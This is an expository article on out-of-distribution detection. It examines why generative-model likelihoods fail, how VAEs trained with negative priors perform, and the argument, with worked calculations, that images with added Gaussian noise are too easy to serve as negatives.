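# The argument that noisy inputs are too easy as negatives for out-of-distribution detectors

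## Background: training a detector on examples it should reject

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. These inputs are also called outliers, while inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution data, inliers or clean data. A classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs has no correct label for a horse, and it will usually return "cat" or "dog" anyway, sometimes with high confidence. Most training assumes that the classes in the training set are the only ones that exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption. A network generally interpolates well within the region its training data cover. Outside that region it extrapolates, which Valdenegro-Toro equates with guessing.

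*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) considers detectors for high-risk fields such as healthcare, where a system that recognises an unfamiliar input can abstain or pass the case to a human expert. Detectors usually consist of a score and a threshold. The score s(x) gives each input x a number, with higher numbers meaning more anomalous, and the detector flags x if s(x) reaches the threshold λ. Setting λ is fairly easy because it takes only in-distribution data. For example, λ can be set so that 95% of inliers pass. Finding a good score is much harder because the possible outliers are unlimited and the training data contain none of them.

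### Measuring a detector

Papers in this field often report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector rates a random outlier as more anomalous than a random inlier. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers, so lower is better.

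Suppose that twenty inliers have the scores 1 to 20, and that five outliers score 8.5, 15.5, 22, 25 and 30. The outlier at 8.5 outranks 8 inliers, the one at 15.5 outranks 15, and the other three each outrank all 20. That puts 83 of the 100 inlier-outlier pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.83. A threshold just above 19 accepts 19 of the 20 inliers (95%), but it also accepts the outliers at 8.5 and 15.5, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If the lowest outlier moved from 8.5 to 18.5, AUROC would rise to 0.93 but FPR95 would stay at 40%, so a detector can rank most outliers well and still accept many of them at a practical threshold.

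Both figures depend heavily on the choice of test outliers. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near-OOD sets, which differ from the in-distribution data only in meaning, from far-OOD sets, which also differ plainly in visual style. A common in-distribution set is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as dogs, horses and trucks. For CIFAR-10, the updated *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses two other collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD. Its far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, the split is instead based on measured difficulty, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes, so near-OOD is harder there by construction.

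The gap between the two groups appears even with a simple detector that flags inputs when a classifier's highest class probability is low. On CIFAR-10, *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.880 and an FPR95 of 48% for this baseline on near-OOD data, compared with 0.907 and 32% on far-OOD data.

### Why a model of the data can fail

One way to score inputs without using outliers is to train a generative model, which learns a probability density p(x) over inputs, and flag any input with low density. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, an invertible network that gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood of SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They used bits per dimension, the negative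 log-likelihood (base 2) divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers were more likely under the model by an average of about 3,300 bits per image, the opposite of what a detector needs.

The same thing happened with two other families of generative model, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not help. However, a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

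Nalisnick and colleagues account for this with a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood around the mean image, which is roughly the same for both datasets. The expected log-likelihood of SVHN minus that of CIFAR-10 is then approximately

½ Tr[H(Σ₂ − Σ₁)]

where H is the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the model's log-density, Σ₁ the covariance of CIFAR-10 and Σ₂ that of SVHN. For a simplified Glow the relevant curvature is negative. SVHN's pixel values vary less than CIFAR-10's, so the difference in covariance contributes a negative factor too, and the product comes out positive whatever the model's parameters. House numbers, in their phrase, "sit inside of" the photographs: similar mean, smaller variance. The account also predicts that greying an image should raise its likelihood, and it does. The expansion is crude, though, and the algebra covers only the simplified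 model.

One competing explanation is that regions of high density can contain almost no probability mass. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density peaks at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance away. A second explanation is that the fitted model has errors, and a third is that low-level pixel features weigh heavily in the likelihood. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, argue that the failure is one case of a wider pattern. Several kinds of network assigned higher estimated density to smooth, simple images than to busy ones, even within the CIFAR-10 test set. Glow produced a similar ranking after training on one complex photograph, though DINOv2 did not fit the pattern well on CIFAR-10. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found the problem in recordings of brain activity too,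 with the highest likelihoods for the most heavily distorted signals, which the distortion had smoothed.

Newer generative models still have this problem. Bomatter and colleagues trained a modern flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and, using likelihood as the score, got an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN. Training on SVHN and testing against CIFAR-10 gave 0.980. An AUROC of 0.105 is much worse than chance, but reversing the score would not fix the detector. With the same score, the CIFAR-10 model separated clean photographs from ones with added Gaussian noise at an AUROC of 1.00, but from blurred ones at only 0.20. The reversed score would therefore detect the house numbers in SVHN and the blurred photographs but miss the noisy ones entirely. The result also suggests that success on noisy images may be poor evidence of success on anything else.

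### Encoders and the variational autoencoder

If likelihood follows low-level pixel statistics too closely, a detector might work better on something other than raw pixels. An encoder is a network that maps an input to a representation, usually a much shorter list of numbers. Representation-based detection flags an input by where its representation lies. This is most appealing when pixel similarity is misleading. For example, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that a white cat can be closer in raw pixels to a dog than to other cats. An encoder that captured whiskers and slit pupils would place the cats' representations close together.

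The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model with two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a distribution q(z|x) over representations z, typically a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. The decoder takes a z drawn from that distribution and outputs a distribution p(x|z) over images. A fixed distribution p(z), the prior, describes where representations should lie overall and is usually a standard normal. To generate a new image, the model draws z from the prior and decodes it.

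The exact likelihood of an image would require an integral over every possible z, which is intractable. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E runs over z drawn from q(z|x). It is the reconstruction term, and it is high when the decoder can recover the image from its representation. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's output for this image departs from the prior. With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior it has a simple form,

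KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

summed over the coordinates of z, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing, and one with μ = 3 and σ = 1 adds 4.5. The two terms of the ELBO pull against each other. Reconstruction improves when different images get clearly different representations, while the KL term shrinks when all representations crowd around the origin.

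A trained VAE offers two outlier scores. One is the likelihood, estimated by the ELBO, where low values count as anomalous. The other is the KL term alone, used in the hope that the encoder will place unfamiliar images far from the prior. Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019), in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, tested both on VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, under three assumptions about how the decoder's output relates to pixel values. Likelihood gave AUROCs of 0.59, 0.25 and 0.19. The KL score gave 0.29, 0.25 and 0.28, so moving from pixels to representations did not by itself solve the problem. Their intuition is that the KL term pulls the representation of every training image towards the prior, but nothing in the objective pushes outliers away from it, so outliers should be expected to end up near the prior too.

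### Negatives

One response is to add negatives to training, which are examples the detector learns to reject. A discriminator is any model trained to separate in-distribution data from negatives. An encoder is also a discriminator if its training drives the representations of negatives away from those of inliers. Bomatter and colleagues use no negatives and instead check whether their model maps an image back to something that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. This raises the AUROC on SVHN from 0.105 to 0.946, but the AUROC is only 0.671 when the outliers are photographs of faces.

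Ruff and colleagues distinguish artificial, auxiliary and true negatives, and rank them as increasingly informative in that order.

The classical procedure for generating artificial negatives draws points uniformly from a box around the data, and in principle this is enough. If the data density is p(x) and the uniform density is u, the ideal discriminator, given equal numbers of inliers and negatives, assigns x the probability p(x)/(p(x) + u) of being an inlier. This probability increases with p(x), so a threshold on it is a threshold on the data density. In high dimensions, however, uniform negatives are too easy to reject. A uniform draw over 3,072 colour values looks like television static, and a discriminator can reject static without learning where the boundary of the photographs lies. A less wasteful artificial example is a noise negative, made by adding random noise ε to a training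 input x, for instance independent Gaussian noise on every colour value. Generating one takes almost no compute and needs no second dataset, and the strength of the noise controls how far the negative strays from the real image.

Auxiliary negatives are real examples from another dataset, such as photographs from the web or articles from Wikipedia. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) established their use for deep detectors. Unlike random pixels or random words, they carry information about what natural images or natural language look like. True negatives are verified anomalies of the kind the detector will face in use, such as a confirmed fault in a machine. Even a few can help considerably, according to Ruff and colleagues, but they are rare and costly, and they seldom represent everything that might go wrong.

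Which negatives count as close to the data depends on the shape of the data. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data concentrate near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space containing it. In a photograph of a mug, for example, turning the mug, moving it across the table, changing its colour or dimming the lamp alters thousands of pixel values in a coordinated way and produces another plausible photograph. These few kinds of change trace out a surface in the space of all possible images. Changing each pixel independently moves the image off that surface almost immediately.

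Outliers can therefore differ from the data in two ways. An off-manifold outlier lies away from the manifold, like a photograph covered in static. An on-manifold outlier lies on the manifold but outside the region that the in-distribution data occupy. For example, if the manifold consists of natural photographs, a clean picture of a horse is an on-manifold outlier for a model of cats and dogs. A near-manifold negative lies outside the in-distribution data but close to the manifold.

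Csiszárik and colleagues argued in 2019 that noisy images are too easy as negatives because an encoder readily tells them from clean ones, although a little noise changes an image only slightly. They argued that images from a generative model make better negatives. Both kinds are artificial negatives, which Ruff and colleagues' ranking places at a single level.

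## The argument as first stated, and the experiment behind it

Csiszárik and colleagues presented the argument at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019, as a small part of a paper on how to stop VAEs from placing outliers near the prior. Their remedy was to train on negatives, and the comparison between noise and other negatives came out of that work. Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that auxiliary negatives improve other detectors, but had not tried them on VAEs. Csiszárik and colleagues published a conference version of their paper in 2022.

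### A second prior for the negatives

Csiszárik and colleagues supplement the VAE's ordinary prior p(z) with a negative prior p̄(z), a second distribution where the encoder should put negatives. Both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The ordinary prior is centred at the origin, and the negative prior is centred at 8 in every coordinate for greyscale images and at 25 for colour images.

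Training then minimises

−ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x̄) ‖ p̄(z))

where x is an inlier and x̄ a negative. The first term is ordinary VAE training. The second is zero when the encoder's output for the negative matches the negative prior exactly, and it grows as the output moves away. A KL divergence is never below zero, so the whole loss is still an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the inliers.

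The distance between the priors determines the penalty for a misplaced negative. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. Greyscale representations have 10 coordinates, and the centres are 8 apart in each, so the divergence between the priors is ½ × 10 × 8² = 320, compared with a KL of about 15 for an ordinary clothing image in one of the trained models. Colour representations have 100 coordinates, and the centres are 25 apart in each, which gives ½ × 100 × 25² = 31,250. The penalty therefore grows with both the number of coordinates and the separation in each one.

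The decoder gets no training on representations near the negative prior, so an outlier encoded there should have a low likelihood because its KL is high and its reconstruction is poor. Both effects appeared in a model with clothing as inliers and handwritten letters as negatives. Handwritten digits, which the model had never seen, had an average KL of 325, almost exactly the distance to the negative prior. Encoding them took 2.2 bits per pixel, against 0.44 for clothing. The KL accounts for about a third of that gap and worse reconstruction for the rest. When Csiszárik and colleagues also trained the decoder to reconstruct the negatives, the figure for digits fell to 0.86, but the AUROC stayed at 0.99 or above.

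They chose the shifts of 8 and 25 by trying several values on two pairs of datasets, clothing against digits and CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Their main results come from the same pairs, so the test outliers influenced a setting of the detector. They also used the same shift for every kind of negative, although the best shift for noisy images may not be the best for letters.

### Where the negatives come from

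Csiszárik and colleagues list four sources of negatives:

- images from an auxiliary dataset
- inliers with independent Gaussian noise on every pixel
- samples that the VAE itself generates
- samples that the VAE generates under an adversarial training scheme

They also tried images made entirely of random pixels, with each value drawn uniformly between black and white.

One objection to using the model's own samples as negatives is that a perfect generator's images would be indistinguishable from inliers, so training an encoder to reject them would make no sense. Csiszárik and colleagues reply that real generators are imperfect even after full training. They add that samples from earlier in training might guide the model to a better final state even if the generator ended up perfect. In preliminary runs, however, ordinary samples sometimes gave the encoder a poor signal, so the team turned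 to the adversarial scheme.

The adversarial scheme works as follows. The encoder and decoder train on inliers as usual. The model also draws a representation z from the ordinary prior and decodes it into an image x̂. The encoder treats x̂ as a negative and learns to place it near the negative prior. The decoder gets an extra loss term,

KL(q(z|x̂) ‖ p(z))

which is small when the encoder places x̂ near the ordinary prior, where inliers belong. The two networks therefore train against each other. If the encoder recognises generated images by some flaw, the decoder can lower its loss by removing that flaw, and the encoder then needs another way to recognise them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same kind of contest, and Lee and colleagues had used one in 2018 to make a classifier less confident on outliers.

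### The argument in four premises

The case against noise takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Csiszárik and colleagues call added noise a "simple and principled" way to sample near the data manifold, but report that it does not generalise well. They suggest that the encoder's task is too easy, so that the noisy images are "semantically" far from the manifold. Generated samples set a harder task, which could teach the encoder to reject a more diverse set of outliers. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

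1. Noisy and clean inputs are easy to separate.
2. The features that separate them do not concern content, so noisy copies are "semantically" far from the data even when their pixel values are close.
3. Such features do not transfer to unseen outliers.
4. Near-manifold negatives force the encoder to learn features that do transfer.

Adding noise to a picture of a shoe on a black background covers the background in grey speckles. An encoder could recognise the noisy copy from the speckles alone and learn nothing about shoes. Such an encoder would treat a handwritten 7 as an inlier, because the 7 also has a clean black background.

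The ease of the task (premise 1), which Csiszárik and colleagues emphasize, cannot be the whole explanation. Telling a letter from a shirt is surely easy too, yet letters were excellent negatives for a model of clothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which concern what the encoder learns from an easy task.

Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because a generated image can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to content. For example, VAEs often generate slightly blurred images, so an encoder could separate real from generated images by their sharpness. That feature might transfer no better than speckles do. The adversarial scheme should reduce this problem, because the decoder's loss falls when it removes the blur, but the remaining flaws may still be unrelated to content.

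### The test on clothing and digits

The main comparison uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, as the inliers. The outliers are the handwritten digits of MNIST. The images in both sets are 28 pixels square. For most kinds of negative, Csiszárik and colleagues trained five models, and they scored the test images by likelihood and by KL. The table gives the mean AUROC, with the standard deviation over runs in brackets. KMNIST (Kuzushiji-MNIST) is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

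| Negatives | AUROC by likelihood | AUROC by KL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.09) |
| Random pixels | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.56 (0.08) |
| Clothing with noise, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.44 (0.01) | 0.70 (0.09) |
| Adversarial samples | 0.70 (0.13) | 0.88 (0.07) |
| KMNIST | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Letters | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |

With noise negatives, the likelihood score stayed slightly below chance, about where it was with no negatives. The KL score was 0.09 higher than the baseline. With five runs each, that difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be a small real gain or luck. The KL score also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to negatives. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained VAEs without negatives and raised the number of coordinates from 10 to 50, 100, 250 and 500, the AUROC by KL was 0.76, 0.73, 0.42 and 0.64.

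The advantage of adversarial samples over noise is clearer, at 0.18 by KL (about 3.5 standard errors) and 0.26 by likelihood. All the greyscale models trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), so longer training cannot explain the difference.

We would expect this pattern if premises 1 to 3 were true. An encoder that had learned only to send speckled images to the negative prior would treat digits much as it did before. However, the same AUROCs could arise if the encoder had never learned to separate noisy clothing from clean clothing, in which case premise 1 would be false. The encoder's accuracy on that task would show whether it had learned it, but Csiszárik and colleagues do not report it. Such a failure seems unlikely, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

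They also report only one noise strength. Weaker noise is harder to detect, so it might have forced the encoder to learn more about the clothing itself. They report noise negatives for only one pair of datasets, although they tested auxiliary and adversarial negatives on the other five inlier-outlier pairings of clothing, digits and letters, as well as on colour images.

The choice of decoder also affects the likelihood score. These models use a Bernoulli decoder, which treats each pixel as either black or white and outputs the probability of white. A mid-grey pixel therefore adds a full bit to the loss even when the decoder reproduces it perfectly, while a pure black or white pixel can add nothing. Clothing images have many more grey pixels than digit images, so this decoder biases likelihood in favour of digits. A Gaussian decoder, which treats pixel values as continuous numbers, does not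 have this bias. With it, the likelihood score reached 0.98 on the same pair without any negatives, whereas noise negatives had failed to fix that score with the Bernoulli decoder. However, the KL score fell to 0.26 with the Gaussian decoder.

### Auxiliary sets and the "wedge"

KMNIST and the letters gave perfect scores, but they are poor evidence for premise 4. Like the digits, they consist of pale handwritten strokes on a black background. They look much more like the test outliers than like clothing, so they are not near-manifold negatives for a model of clothing. The encoder may have just learned to tell handwriting from clothes.

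Csiszárik and colleagues saw that the choice of auxiliary set matters. They ran all six assignments of inlier and outlier among the three datasets, each time with the remaining dataset as the auxiliary negatives. These are the AUROCs by KL with the Bernoulli decoder:

| Inliers | Outliers | Auxiliary set | No negatives | Auxiliary negatives | Adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | Letters | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
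| Clothing | Letters | Digits | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Digits | Clothing | Letters | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Digits | Letters | Clothing | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Letters | Clothing | Digits | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Letters | Digits | Clothing | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the failure they discuss. A model trained on letters, with pictures of clothing as negatives, was still worse than chance at detecting digits by KL, and it scored 0.58 by likelihood with or without the negatives. They hypothesize that an auxiliary set must "wedge in between" the inliers and the outliers, and that clothing does not lie between letters and digits.

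The row above it is harder to explain. Digits resemble letters much more than clothing does, so on an everyday notion of similarity they should lie between the two. Yet with digits as negatives the letters model detected clothing at only 0.54, no better than with no negatives. When digits and letters swapped roles, the result was 1.00. One possible reason is that some letters look like digits, as O and I do, so that some of the negatives were almost inliers. In any case the hypothesis comes with no measure of what lies between what, so it can explain a failure afterwards but cannot predict one. (The likelihood score was 0.98 in this case with or without the negatives, so the failure was confined to the representations.)

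The same row contains the paper's best evidence for premise 4. The letters model detected clothing at 0.98 when trained with adversarial samples, which imitate letters, as negatives. Training with real digits as negatives had not made the encoder reject clothing. The Gaussian decoder gave a similar result, with 0.91 for imitation letters and 0.49 for real digits. A run with noisy letters would have been a useful comparison, because clothing resembles neither kind of artificial negative.

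For colour images, the auxiliary negatives were ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and house numbers as outliers, they raised the likelihood score's AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on the decoder. These negatives look far more like the inliers than the outliers, so similarity to the test outliers cannot explain the gain, which gives premise 4 some support. But this ImageNet set has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, and its variety may have mattered more than its similarity to CIFAR-10.

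A later VAE has a similar limit on how far its auxiliary data help. Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Bigeminal Priors Variational Auto-encoder*, trained one model on two datasets, each with its own prior. Both priors were centred at the origin but had different spreads. With clothing as the inliers and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, as the second dataset, the AUROC against digits was 1.000. It was also 1.000 against house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and a set of German traffic signs as the second dataset. In both cases the second dataset again has something in common with the outliers. Speed-limit signs, for example, contain numerals.

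The gains did not extend to every dataset. When Ran and colleagues combined CIFAR-10 with Fashion-MNIST, the likelihoods of digits and house numbers fell, as they should, but those of traffic signs and Japanese characters did not. They concluded that the benefit usually reaches only data near the two training sets. This is more pessimistic than the wedge hypothesis, under which a well-placed auxiliary set should also help with outliers beyond it. Adding a third dataset to training extended the benefit to more kinds of data.

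### Where adversarial negatives lowered the score

Adversarial negatives beat the baseline on the KL score for all six pairs of greyscale datasets, with both decoders. The likelihood results are more mixed. With the Gaussian decoder and clothing as inliers, adversarial negatives lowered the likelihood AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80 against digits and from 0.97 to 0.85 against letters. With house numbers as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the Gaussian model's likelihood score and from 0.87 to 0.70 for the Bernoulli model's KL score.

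Csiszárik and colleagues point out that the method helps in most cases where the likelihood baseline fails. All four of these losses occurred where the baseline was already good, and someone building a detector for unknown outliers can't tell in advance which case applies. With clothing as inliers and digits as outliers, the plain Gaussian VAE scored 0.98 using likelihood, while the best model with adversarial negatives scored 0.88. Adversarial training with the Bernoulli decoder also worsened the fit to the inliers, from 0.44 to 0.68 bits per pixel on unseen clothing.

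On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC by likelihood rose from at most 0.59 without negatives to 0.81, 0.84 and 0.82 with adversarial negatives under the three decoders. But Csiszárik and colleagues also trained these models for 300 epochs, compared with 100 for the other colour models, and applied spectral normalisation to the encoder's convolutional layers, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. They did not report a baseline with the same two changes, so some of the improvement may have come from the training rather than the negatives.

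The KL scores of these models were identical to their likelihood scores, at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.82, probably because the negative prior was shifted so far. An image at the centre of the negative prior has a KL of 31,250, or nearly 15 bits for each of its 3,072 colour values. The average SVHN and CIFAR-10 images in the Glow experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues differed by only about one bit per colour value. Once the encoder moves an image even part of the way to the negative prior, the reconstruction term has little influence on its likelihood.

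### A contrary result for noise

A year later, *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reported a perfect score on the same pair, using a different VAE with noise negatives. Its method also adds Gaussian noise to the training images and a KL loss for the noisy copies, but the target for a noisy copy has the same centre as the representation of the clean image, and only its spread is set separately. The encoder therefore learns to represent noisy images with more uncertainty, rather than to move them to a distant region.

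Ran and colleagues score a test image by the KL divergence between the encoder's output and this target, divided by the largest such divergence among the noisy training images. The AUROC was 1.000 both for clothing against digits and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Taken at face value, the first result contradicts premise 3, because a model that saw only noisy clothing as negatives separated digits from clothing perfectly.

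There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. The stated decision rule flags an image as an outlier when its ratio is at or below the threshold, but in the reported results outliers have higher ratios than inliers. With perfect separation, choosing the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 1 into 0. The experiment also changed both the training and the score, because the plain VAE in the comparison used likelihood, so it is unclear how much the noise contributed. Finally, Ran and colleagues again got 1.000 when they reversed the roles in training, with noisy images as the inliers and clean ones as the negatives. If both assignments work equally well, the model may not have needed noise as an example of what to reject.

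Ran and colleagues themselves write that added noise cannot capture the characteristics of outliers in real applications. They suggest using GAN samples or adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) instead.

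## Why added noise is easy to detect

Csiszárik and colleagues did not measure premise 1, that noisy and clean inputs are easy to separate, but geometry and basic statistics are enough to check it for the noise they used. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on images of 28 × 28 pixels, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

### How far noise moves an image, and in which direction

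An image with d pixels is a point in d-dimensional space. Isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation s to each coordinate. The squared length of the added vector ε is a sum of d squares that each average s², so

E‖ε‖² = d s²

and the length is about s√d. For large d it barely varies, with a standard deviation of about s/√2 however many pixels there are. With s = 0.25 and d = 784, noise moves an image by 7 units, give or take 0.18. Painting a white square of 7 × 7 pixels on a black background also moves an image by 7 units. The change to each pixel is modest, but the noisy copies all lie in a thin shell around the clean image.

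If the data manifold has k dimensions and is roughly flat around the image, k of the d mutually perpendicular directions run along it and the others lead away. Isotropic noise favours no direction, so on average a share k/d of its squared length lies along the manifold. The VAEs for greyscale images had 10 coordinates, and k = 10 gives a share of 10/784, or 1.3%. The noise then moves the image about 0.8 units along the manifold and nearly 7 units away from it, so noisy copies are almost purely off-manifold outliers. Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026) add in *The Geometry of Noise* that when k is much smaller than d, the shells for different noise strengths hardly overlap, so an image's distance from the manifold reveals how much noise it contains.

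However, the figure of 10 is a modelling choice, and measurements of k vary widely. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) lists earlier estimates for MNIST that range from 5 to 13. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), estimates from several methods settle between 13 and 31 for individual digits. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to images of the digit 1 and got values from 8 to 85. The same estimators gave values from 3.5 to 26 for pictures of a sculpted face, where the correct value is probably 3 because only the camera position and lighting varied.

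The highest figures come from *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. Near the manifold, the model's corrections point back towards it, so subtracting the number of independent directions among them from the number of pixels gives the manifold's dimension. For Fashion-MNIST, the estimated dimension was 125 for sneakers and 596 for pullovers, with the other eight classes in between. The share of the noise along the manifold would then range from 16% to 76%.

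Some of this disagreement may come from differences in scale. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension through the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the data, so the knit of a pullover adds dimensions only when the radius is small. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) found dimensions far below the number of pixels in every dataset it measured, including the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even if the manifold has 596 dimensions, 188 directions lead away from it, and the noise moves a pullover image 3.4 units along them.

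### A worked example of detection

Noise can move an image far from the original and still go undetected, because the detector receives only the noisy image and cannot compare it with the clean one. To detect the noise, it needs a quantity that it can predict for clean images and that changes when noise is added.

The strength of fine detail is one such quantity. It can be measured by predicting each pixel from its neighbours, for example as their average, and taking the error, called the residual. Suppose that in clean images the residuals at all 784 pixels are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and that noise adds to them at full strength. Their mean square in clean images is then 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. The square of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance v has variance 2v², so the mean square for a single clean image has a standard error of 0.0025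 × √(2/784), or about 0.000126.

Noise with s = 0.25 adds 0.0625 to the mean square and raises it to 0.065. The increase is about 495 standard errors. In general, if τ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals, the increase in standard errors is

(s²/τ²) √(d/2)

The table gives the results for several strengths, with the AUROC for telling noisy from clean images by this one number.

| Noise (s) | Distance moved | Increase in standard errors | AUROC |
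|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.0 | 495 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Noise of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps between black and white, and few people would notice it. Yet a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images would accept only about 9% of images with this noise.

The most important assumption is that every clean image has equally strong residuals. This isn't true of real clothes, since a patterned shirt has far more fine detail than a plain one. If the clean mean square varied between garments with a standard deviation of 0.001, noise with s = 0.25 would still stand out by about 62 standard deviations, but noise with s = 0.02 by only 0.4. Dependence between residuals matters less. If only the 188 directions that lead away from the pullover manifold were usable, the increase for s = 0.25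 would still be 242 standard errors, down from 495.

In Fashion-MNIST, the speckled background is a simpler cue. Most of the background is exactly black in clean images, so the residuals there are zero and even very weak noise is easy to detect. If the software resets negative pixel values to 0 after adding noise, about half of the background pixels stay black and the rest turn grey, so the chance that 100 background pixels all stay black is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

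Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, saw something similar when they moved images of digits and clothes at right angles to an estimated manifold. The background changed most, which they attribute to clean images varying least in those directions. They moved images by 0.1 to 1 unit, so noise with s = 0.25 moves an image at least seven times as far.

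Photographs rarely have a background this uniform, but noise can be easy to detect in them too. On CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues' likelihood score detected it easily.

### What a network has to compute

A convolutional network needs very few weights to measure fine detail. One filter subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, and a second filter does the reverse. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero, so the two outputs add up to the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. Global average pooling averages these differences over the whole image. In flat regions of a clean image, the differences are close to zero. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s makes them average 2s/√π, which is 0.28 for s = 0.25, and a final layer only has to compare the image's average with a threshold.

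Engineers used the same idea before neural networks became the standard way to estimate noise. *Image and Texture Independent Deep Learning Noise Estimation using Multiple Frames* (2022) describes methods that pass the image through a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes smooth variation. Other classical methods estimate the noise from patches with little texture, which lowers the risk of mistaking patterned fabric for noise.

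In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of almost exactly this design. It had two convolutional layers with ReLU, global average pooling and one linear layer, with at most 30,000 weights. In one version, the network had to estimate t, a number between 0 and 1, from a mixture (1 − t)x + tε of an image x and Gaussian noise ε. Its mean squared error was on the order of 10⁻⁴, so its estimates were typically off by about 0.01.

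That is close to the best possible result. Sun and colleagues calculated that when the original image is known, the variance of t given the noisy version is roughly t²/(2d). They checked this on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, using an ideal estimator with access to all 50,000 training images. At t = 0.5, the formula gives 0.41 × 10⁻⁴ and the estimator gave 0.37 × 10⁻⁴. Averaged over all values of t, the formula gives about 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. The small network was given none of the images in advance, but its error was of a similar order.

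Kadkhodaie and colleagues did much the same with photographs of faces and bedrooms. Their network had four convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. It estimated noise levels up to 3 almost perfectly and also worked well on noise stronger than any it had trained on. To generate images, they use a statistic much like the one in the worked example. A second network removes the noise, and they estimate s as the length of what it removed divided by √d.

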